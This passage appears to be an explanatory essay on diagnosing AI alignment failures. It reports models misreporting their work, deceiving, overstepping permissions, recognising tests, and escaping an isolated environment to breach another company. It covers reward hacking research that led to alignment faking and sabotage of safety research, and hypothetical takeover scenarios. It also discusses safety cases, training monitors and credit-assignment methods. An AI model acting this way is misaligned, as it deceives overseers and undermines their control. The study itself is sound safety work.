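Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model had fallen short in alignment tests. It was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and sometimes did not accurately report what it had or had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when that could be unsafe.

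GPT-6 Astra had done well on tests of this kind. When OpenAI ran it through a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from the company's own use of Codex, the model received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

GPT-6.1 Astra was, however, more persistent than earlier models. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Jain on a trade-off between keeping a model within its authority and stopping it from giving up on difficult tasks. If OpenAI had tested only its persistence, the model might have looked like a clear success.

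Training had therefore not produced the behaviour the designers intended, and OpenAI caught the failure when deciding whether to release the model. The tests for deception were part of the reason for its decision, although OpenAI had seldom let such tests block a launch before the GPT-4o episode. Neither CNA nor CBS News reports the scores or the pass mark, so outsiders cannot tell how close the decision was.

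*Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes a *Journal* report that OpenAI hoped to reuse the model's base for further reinforcement learning. That suggests the company thought later training could correct the fault. The post also reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision to pull the model as part of the "normal course" of business. That description is reasonable if a developer expects to discard some candidates, as a factory does with parts. But thezvi expects such problems to recur, and if bad candidates become more common, more of them will pass the same tests.

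A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, did reach users. OpenAI's report on the model, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found that it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test can pass without being safe to release, even if nobody trained it on that test. thezvi therefore thinks that similar scores from a newer model may conceal a decline in alignment.

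### Safety cases for training runs

Testing a model before release is too late if the model can do harm during development. In the summer of 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated environment and breached Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and strengthened its isolation and monitoring. It kept certain larger reinforcement learning runs on hold for longer while it raised its safety and security requirements, and restarted one large run on 28 August.

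A month later, OpenAI proposed a more general rule in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day of the news about GPT-6.1 Astra. The paper argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. Ideally these documents would be *safety cases*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI applies the idea to training runs instead, and treats safety cases as a distant aim because each new level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

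A test score can be one piece of evidence in a safety case, but the developer also has to explain why that evidence is good enough. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes some of what OpenAI wants developers to do:

- Check the training data, partly by hand, and penalise models that exploit flaws in their training environments.
- Track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds that would stop the run.
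- Keep records of the models' actions that nobody can alter.
- Monitor the models during training, with a system that can alert a person and pause the run before it leads to harm.

The guidelines also recommend hiding a model's written reasoning from automated graders. If the reward depended on that reasoning, training could teach the model to write harmless-looking reasoning while behaving just as badly. Keeping the reasoning out of the reward gives engineers a better chance of using it to detect faults. Penalising exploits, by contrast, can teach the model to evade whatever method detects them, so a developer would need a separate check for exploits that method missed.

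According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, several senior managers should review the safety case, and any one of them should be able to veto the run. Those responsible for training should also be held accountable in their performance reviews for the safety case and any incidents. As with two tests, several reviewers are much better than one only if they notice different problems. Reviewers who all rely on the same favourable test results may miss the same fault.

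The report also mentions a requirement to trace how a misaligned model's outputs were used, for example to train or grade other models. Rejecting the model doesn't undo its influence on later models' training, which is partly how goblin references spread among OpenAI's models.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, but OpenAI has since described reviews for later stages in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it is released to the public. During research, the company relies more on isolation and monitoring because it is less certain of the model's alignment.

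ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Transluce, one of the outside assessors, will also examine OpenAI's alignment evaluations themselves for gaps and possible improvements. Before OpenAI released the new GPT-4o in 2025, such a review might have revealed that the company had no test for sycophancy.

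## Finding which part was at fault

The rewards and the review before release probably both contributed to OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update. To locate a fault, alignment researchers often ask instead whether the failure was outer (in the objective) or inner (in what the model learned from it). Rohin Shah, the first author of DeepMind's 2022 paper on goal misgeneralisation, once asked more than ten full-time alignment researchers to classify two failures this way, and many gave a pair of answers that cannot both be right.

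In the first scenario, an AI writes changes to a codebase and earns a reward each time programmers accept a change as useful. The programmers never misjudge a change during training. After release, the AI imprisons people and forces them to spend all day accepting useless changes. The second scenario is the same, except that the AI had noticed it was in training and wrote useful changes only to convince the programmers that it was helpful, while already planning to take over.

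A majority called the first failure outer, and almost everyone called the second inner. But the second scenario only adds information to the first. Anyone who is sure the second failure is inner should think the first is either inner or impossible to classify without knowing more.

Shah suspects that the wording misled people, because a story about the training process sounds like an outer failure and a story about what the model was thinking sounds like an inner one. Most serious failures involve both. His survey was small and informal, and people changed their minds quickly after discussion, so it mainly shows that first impressions are unreliable. Careful definitions also conflict, which is a harder problem.

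### Three ways to classify a failure

One way to locate the fault is to ask whether the design objective departs from the designers' wishes (an outer failure) or the model's behaviour departs from the design objective (an inner failure). For the coding AI, the design objective could be "how useful a programmer judges the change to be" or "whether a programmer accepts the change". The two agreed throughout training. Once the AI has imprisoned its users, it does badly on the first and very well on the second, so the same failure is inner under the first description and outer under the second. To choose between these descriptions, we would have to know what reward the designers would have given in a situation that never arose.

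The housing association has a milder version of this problem. The inspector never saw a leaseholder's message during training. The unnecessary visits count as an inner failure if the inspector knew that leaseholders pay for their own repairs, and as an outer failure if the inspector wrongly believed that the association pays for everyone. Yet the 1,000 messages, the rewards and the trained model are identical in both cases. One commenter on Shah's argument concluded that a reward nobody gave is a silly basis for classifying a failure, because it cannot have affected the model.

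This difficulty doesn't arise in CoinRun, where the reward function is a short program and everyone agrees what reward it would give for a coin in a new place.

Another way to find the fault is to look only at the feedback the model actually received, without considering imaginary situations. The failure is outer if some of that feedback was bad, and inner if all of it was good but the model still behaved badly later. This helps in choosing a fix, since bad feedback calls for a better feedback process, while bad generalisation calls for more varied data or a different inductive bias.

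But this classification depends on how we define good feedback. If good feedback means rewarding useful changes and nothing else, both of Shah's scenarios are inner failures. If it means rewarding useful changes only when the AI wrote them for the right reasons, the second is an outer failure, because the programmers rewarded changes that the AI wrote to deceive them. The first is then ambiguous, because we don't know the AI's reasons.

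Mixed cases are also awkward. Suppose the inspector had misjudged 3 of the 1,000 tenants' cases. A strict reading of the test would then attribute the visits to leaseholders to faulty feedback, even though correcting those three scores would not have changed anything the leaseholders complained about.

The remaining way to find which part was at fault is to ask whether incorrect rewards or inductive bias mainly caused the failure. This deals sensibly with the inspector's three mistakes, but it requires a main cause, and often there isn't one.

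Shah advises against sorting arbitrary failures into outer and inner. He accepts that CoastRunners is a clear example of specification gaming and CoinRun of goal misgeneralisation, but expects many cases to fit neither category cleanly. He finds the ideas more useful for planning. Designers can choose a definition of good feedback, build a process that provides it, and then search for new situations in which the AI would act badly. He would prefer that designers discuss the quality of the feedback, the range of the data, and what the model knows that its overseers do not.

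That advice is good before training, but engineers whose model has already failed still have to decide what to change.

### How much the rewards would have had to change

Richard Ngo has described several ways to tell outer failures from inner ones. The simplest is to put the trained model in a new environment and score it with the original reward. If the model competently does something undesirable there, a high score means the failure is outer and a low score means it is inner. Ngo recognises that this works best when the new environment resembles the old one, as when a Go program trained against computers plays a person. In a very different environment, there may be several reasonable ways to extend the reward.

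More usefully, he proposes asking how much the rewards *in training* would have had to change to prevent the misbehaviour. The rewards were at fault if correcting a few training examples would have made a big difference, and the inductive bias was at fault if the misbehaviour would have persisted even after large changes to the rewards.

We need to decide how to measure the size of a change. To stop the housing model from closing requests without repairing anything, the engineers would have had to change the reward for nearly every request it closed, perhaps hundreds of them. But they could have made all those changes by rewriting one rule. Counting edits to the rule seems better here, because it reflects how easily the engineers could have avoided the mistake.

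The proposal has a larger gap, as in the leaseholders' case. Every reward there was already correct, so under Ngo's measure the fault would lie with the inductive bias. Yet training on a few messages from leaseholders might have solved the problem without changing the reward rule or the inductive bias, just as training on a few changed levels mostly did in CoinRun.

The forum post *My preferred framings for reward misspecification and goal misgeneralisation*, which builds on Shah's and Ngo's work, separates the training environment from the reward and the learning algorithm. It discusses a simulated game of hide-and-seek in which the hiders exploited a glitch to throw a ramp out of the play area so the seekers could not use it. People usually blame the reward, but the simulated physics was also broken, and fixing either might have stopped the trick.

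Listing possible causes is easier than finding the real ones. The post suggests that rewarding the CoinRun agent more for reaching the coin quickly might have helped it generalise. But when the coin is always at the right-hand end, running right is also the quickest way to reach it, so the bonus would reward the goal of running right as much as the goal of getting the coin. One commenter also objected that a list of causes does not divide the work of building safe AI into problems that designers could solve separately.

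Ngo's measure also applies to a system that keeps learning after release. If a little further feedback would have corrected the system before it did serious harm, he would blame the developers' choice of rewards. He sees no need for a sharp boundary between a goal that takes 10 updates to correct and one that takes 100,000.

### Rewards that depend only on behaviour

In a reply to Shah, the researcher Steven Byrnes defended the distinction for training where feedback depends only on what the AI does. He would call both of Shah's scenarios inner failures, because nobody can point to a moment in training when the AI did something the programmers did not intend and was rewarded for it.

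Byrnes calls such rewards "behaviourist" in *The technical alignment problem*, last revised in January 2026. They include almost every reward in the reinforcement learning literature, such as points for winning at chess or balancing a pole. Hiding a model's written reasoning from automated graders, as OpenAI recommends, would also help keep rewards behaviourist.

The distinction becomes less clear when the reward also depends on what the AI is thinking. Suppose a tool inspects the coding AI's internal activity and lowers the reward when it detects an intention to deceive. If the tool misses the plan to take over, we could blame the reward for approving a deceptive AI or the learning process for producing one. Byrnes thinks advanced AI will need rewards of this kind, because he expects behaviourist rewards to produce dangerously misaligned systems. His defence of the distinction therefore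 applies mainly to a kind of training he hopes developers of advanced AI will avoid.

Byrnes also describes a case in which improving inner alignment would be harmful. In the AI designs he considers, the system learns to estimate how much reward each plan will bring, and inner alignment means that these estimates are accurate. If they were perfectly accurate, the system would expect the most reward from hacking its own reward signal. Teaching it this would improve its inner alignment, but its designers would not want it to learn this. He therefore recommends judging each update by whether it brings the system closer to what its designers intend.

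Shah replied that we could keep the distinction for rewards that depend on thoughts by defining good feedback as feedback that encourages the right actions for the right reasons. He mainly objected that most real failures would still be mixtures.

### Deciding who is responsible before the run

Some of the confusion arises because designers never decided what the reward was supposed to cover. Suppose an AI is trained to answer questions, with a point for each right answer and a penalty for each wrong one, and it kidnaps people and makes them ask it easy questions. We are inclined to blame the rest of training, because the reward seems complete for the task of answering questions. But we are also inclined to blame the reward, because a penalty for kidnapping might have prevented this if the situation had come up in training.

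One proposed solution is to decide in advance which responsibilities belong to the reward and which to the rest of the training process. The housing association could agree that the inspector must score every decision correctly, that the person collecting messages must include every kind of resident, and that the engineers must choose a model that can read a tenancy record. The visits to leaseholders would then be the fault of whoever collected the messages, and nobody would need to guess how the inspector would have scored them.

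An agreement like this can still be unreasonable. If it made the inspector responsible for teaching the model about residents who never write in, no inspector could comply. The agreement can also leave a task unassigned, for example if everyone assumes somebody else is checking whether the messages are representative.

Hubinger's training stories help to expose such gaps, because designers have to explain how the parts will work together. A story has two halves. The *training goal* describes how the finished model should work and why any model that fits the description would be desirable. The *training rationale* gives the constraints the trained model must satisfy, such as scoring well on the data, and the reasons training should produce the intended model rather than another that satisfies them.

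| Part of the story | What the association might have written | What the first month shows |
|---|---|---|
| How the model should work | It reads the line about tenancy and works out who is responsible | The model does not do this |
| Why that would be desirable | Whoever is responsible makes the repair | Still true |
| Constraints | It must score about 1,000 in training, as the intended model would | True, but a model that books every visit also scores 1,000 |
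| Why to expect this model | A model that ignored the tenancy line would lose points | False, because every message came from a tenant |

The false statement is about the data, so that is where the association should look.

Hubinger illustrates the idea with an image classifier that is meant to recognise cats by the visual cues people use. Work on adversarial examples is evidence against the story that training produces such a classifier. He wants designers to estimate how far training would miss its goal if one of their assumptions were slightly wrong. He also warns that if their rationale rests only on inductive bias, they cannot check during training whether they are getting the right model.

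Training stories are hard to write because nobody can yet predict in much detail how a trained large language model will work. Designers who write the story after the run can adjust it to fit the result, so a story written before the run is better evidence.

### Dividing the blame by experiment

A training story may contain two false assumptions. Engineers can find out how much each one contributed to the failure by correcting them separately and training again. Suppose a model misbehaves in 40% of test conversations, and the engineers suspect both the reward and the data. They train three more versions.

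| Reward | Data | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 40% |
| Corrected | Original | 25% |
| Original | Broadened | 20% |
| Corrected | Broadened | 2% |

The credit for each fix depends on which one the engineers count first. If they count the reward fix first, it removes 15 percentage points and the data fix removes another 23. If they count the data fix first, it removes 20 points and the reward fix removes another 18. Averaged over both orders, the reward fix accounts for 16.5 points and the data fix for 21.5. These add up to the 38 points that the two fixes removed, and the remaining 2 points have some other cause.

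This average is an example of the *Shapley value*, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the gains from cooperation. It treats the fixes evenly, but its precision can be misleading. The five-point difference between 21.5 and 16.5 equals the difference between the 25% and 20% in the table. If the engineers tested each version on 100 conversations, chance would typically shift that difference by about six points. Differences between random seeds would add to the uncertainty.

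The average can also hide whether engineers need one fix or both. Suppose that either fix alone reduces misbehaviour from 40% to 4%, and both together reduce it to 2%. Each fix gets credit for 19 percentage points. Each would get the same credit if neither had any effect alone but both together reduced misbehaviour to 2%. In the first case the engineers could apply either fix and stop, while in the second they need both. They should therefore keep the whole table and not just the averages.

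Testing every combination quickly becomes expensive. Two possible faults require four versions of the model and five require 32, before anyone repeats a run with another seed. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, estimate the contribution of a training stage, such as fine-tuning, without retraining. They define the effect of stage S on the model's response to an input x as

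effect of S = γ(x, θ) − γ(x, θ without S)

Here γ measures the behaviour of interest and θ is the model's actual final parameters. "θ without S" is the parameters the run would have reached if it had skipped every update in stage S and carried out all the others. The method approximates how removing each update would have affected the later ones, then adds up the results. In tests on image classification and toxic text, it identified stages in which the model had learned misleading correlations.

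The method adds up the effects of individual updates, so its estimate for two stages together is always the sum of its estimates for each. It therefore cannot show that two stages do harm only in combination, as in the example where the engineers needed both fixes. Skipping a stage also removes anything useful the model learned from it, so an engineer who wants to know whether that stage's reward was faulty would learn more from rerunning it with a better reward.

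### A shortcut that led to wider misbehaviour

*Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, November 2025) provides a real case with mixed causes. The researchers told a language model about ways to pass coding tests without solving the problem, either in its instructions or by training it on synthetic documents. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training where those shortcuts worked, and the model learned to use them.

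It also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to passing coding exercises. It pretended to share its developers' aims, undermined safety research and cooperated with people with harmful intentions. Researchers call this spread from a narrow lesson to broad misbehaviour *emergent misalignment*.

The shortcut was specification gaming, since the reward favoured it. The wider misbehaviour is harder to classify. The model failed to generalise as intended, but this does not meet the definition of goal misgeneralisation, which requires correct feedback. Calling the whole failure an outer one would describe the feedback accurately, but would not explain why what the model learned from coding tests affected its behaviour elsewhere.

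A later forum post, *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, lists three remedies that worked for MacDiarmid and colleagues: preventing the shortcut, making safety training more diverse, and changing the training instruction to present the shortcut as acceptable. The changed instruction, known as *inoculation prompting*, left the shortcut in place but reduced the spread of misbehaviour. A plausible explanation is that a model learns to ignore its developers' wishes more generally when it takes a shortcut they have forbidden, but not when they have allowed it.

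Several remedies worked, so the success of one does not prove that it corrected the original fault. The reward was wrong whatever instructions the model received, and a coding assistant that passes tests without solving the problem is still not what its designers wanted. It would therefore be odd to say that the main mistake was failing to give the model permission to cheat.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the effect in a simpler setting that other researchers can inspect. They took 103 coding problems, made the tests incorrect, and left ways to pass them without a proper solution. They then trained the 70-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.3 for 24 steps of reinforcement learning. To measure wider misbehaviour, they averaged ten scores, eight from conversations that an automated auditor designed to provoke various kinds of misconduct.

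| What the researchers changed | Did the model learn the shortcut? | Wider misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes, using it almost 100% of the time | Rose, to between 0.25 and 0.36 in each run |
| They closed the loopholes | No | No similar rise |
| The training instruction presented the shortcut as acceptable | Yes | About as low as in models that never learned the shortcut |
| The model first read documents presenting the shortcut as acceptable | Yes, and faster | Rose further, to between 0.37 and 0.55 in each run |

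The second row is good evidence that the exploitable reward was a cause, since models that never learned the shortcut did not become more misaligned in the same way. The third row shows that the reward's effect depended on the instructions given with it.

The last row is surprising. Jose and Stastny had trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents which said that exploiting loopholes helps developers find and fix them. Afterwards, the model described such shortcuts favourably and defended this view when questioned. Yet after learning the shortcut, it became more misaligned than models that had never read the documents. There were only five runs without the documents and four with them, but every run with them scored higher on misalignment than every run without. The probability of such a complete separation by chance is 1 in 126, or about 0.8%.

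The documents did influence later training when they linked the shortcut to particular ethical views. Models that learned the shortcut then adopted those views too. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association more easily than override an old one, such as the one between cheating and bad character. If so, what the model had learned before reinforcement learning was another cause of the spread. Asking a model what it thinks of its own behaviour may also mislead engineers looking for a fault, because the model's favourable answers poorly predicted what it would learn next.

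### Why the spread is hard to reproduce

Other attempts have found a weaker effect. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) reports experiments at the UK AI Security Institute on four open models with 7 billion to 120 billion parameters. Most of the models learned to exploit the coding tests, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. When the instructions described the shortcuts, the most misaligned models listed in the paper misbehaved in about 4% to 6% of tests on average.

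Models that had learned about the shortcuts from documents sometimes did worse. One misbehaved 12.8% of the time on average across six tests, but nearly 11 of those 12.8 points came from a single test, in which it misbehaved 65% of the time. A comparison model, trained in the same way but with the shortcuts disabled, had also become slightly more likely to misbehave. Without that comparison, the researchers might have blamed the shortcuts for the whole increase.

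One cause of the misbehaviour was a configuration error. It led Golechha and colleagues to run some models with both the documents and the instructions, and these runs produced their most extreme examples. The error was a failure by the standard of execution, and it added to whatever effect the exploitable reward had.

They also found that a penalty for moving away from the original model could hide the shortcut. Models trained with this penalty still exploited the tests, but their written reasoning described a genuine attempt to solve the problem. They also misbehaved less in other situations, so limited misbehaviour elsewhere does not prove that the original fault is gone.

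The changed instruction also gave a confusing result. A reader pointed out that an instruction to use the shortcut had led to the highest average misbehaviour, which seemed to contradict Anthropic's finding. The researchers agreed with the reader that low rates and wide error bars made it hard to conclude much. Jose and Stastny's clearer result supports Anthropic's, but we don't yet know how widely it applies. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog reports that longer training sometimes weakened the effect of inoculation prompting, and that good instructions could be hard to choose in advance.

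An intervention may also hide misbehaviour without removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can leave emergent misalignment that appears only when something in the context triggers it. The 2% in the invented example could therefore be too low if the model still misbehaves when a conversation resembles its training. Engineers should test for this before concluding that they have found and fixed the fault.

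### An order for the checks

It makes sense to begin with faults that are easy to test for and would distort the evidence from later checks. Engineers should keep checking after finding one fault, because correcting it may remove only part of the problem.

1. Code: compare what the program computed with the written plan, testing each term of the reward and the configuration of each run. If they differ, and correcting the difference removes the misbehaviour, the code was at fault.
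2. Optimiser: check whether the model already misbehaves in training situations where doing so lowers its score. If other runs of the same procedure score better and behave properly, this run fell short. If they all fall short, try longer training or a larger model, the remedies that *A misalignment taxonomy* suggests for a model that has not learned its objective even in training.
3. Reward: find examples of the misbehaviour from training and see how the reward scored them. If they scored as well as the intended behaviour or better, the reward was at fault. If a reward model supplied the scores, ask the people who labelled its data to judge the same examples, to see whether the labels or the reward model caused the error.
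4. Data: if the reward would have penalised the misbehaviour but no training situation gave it the chance, add some of the missing situations and retrain with several seeds. If the misbehaviour disappears, the original data were too narrow. If another model behaves well after training on the original data, the choice of model shares the blame.
5. Release: whatever the other checks find, look at which tests the model passed, whether any of them could have detected the misbehaviour, and what people did with the results. If no test could have detected it, the tests were inadequate. If a test or a reviewer raised a warning and the developer released the model anyway, the fault was in the decision.
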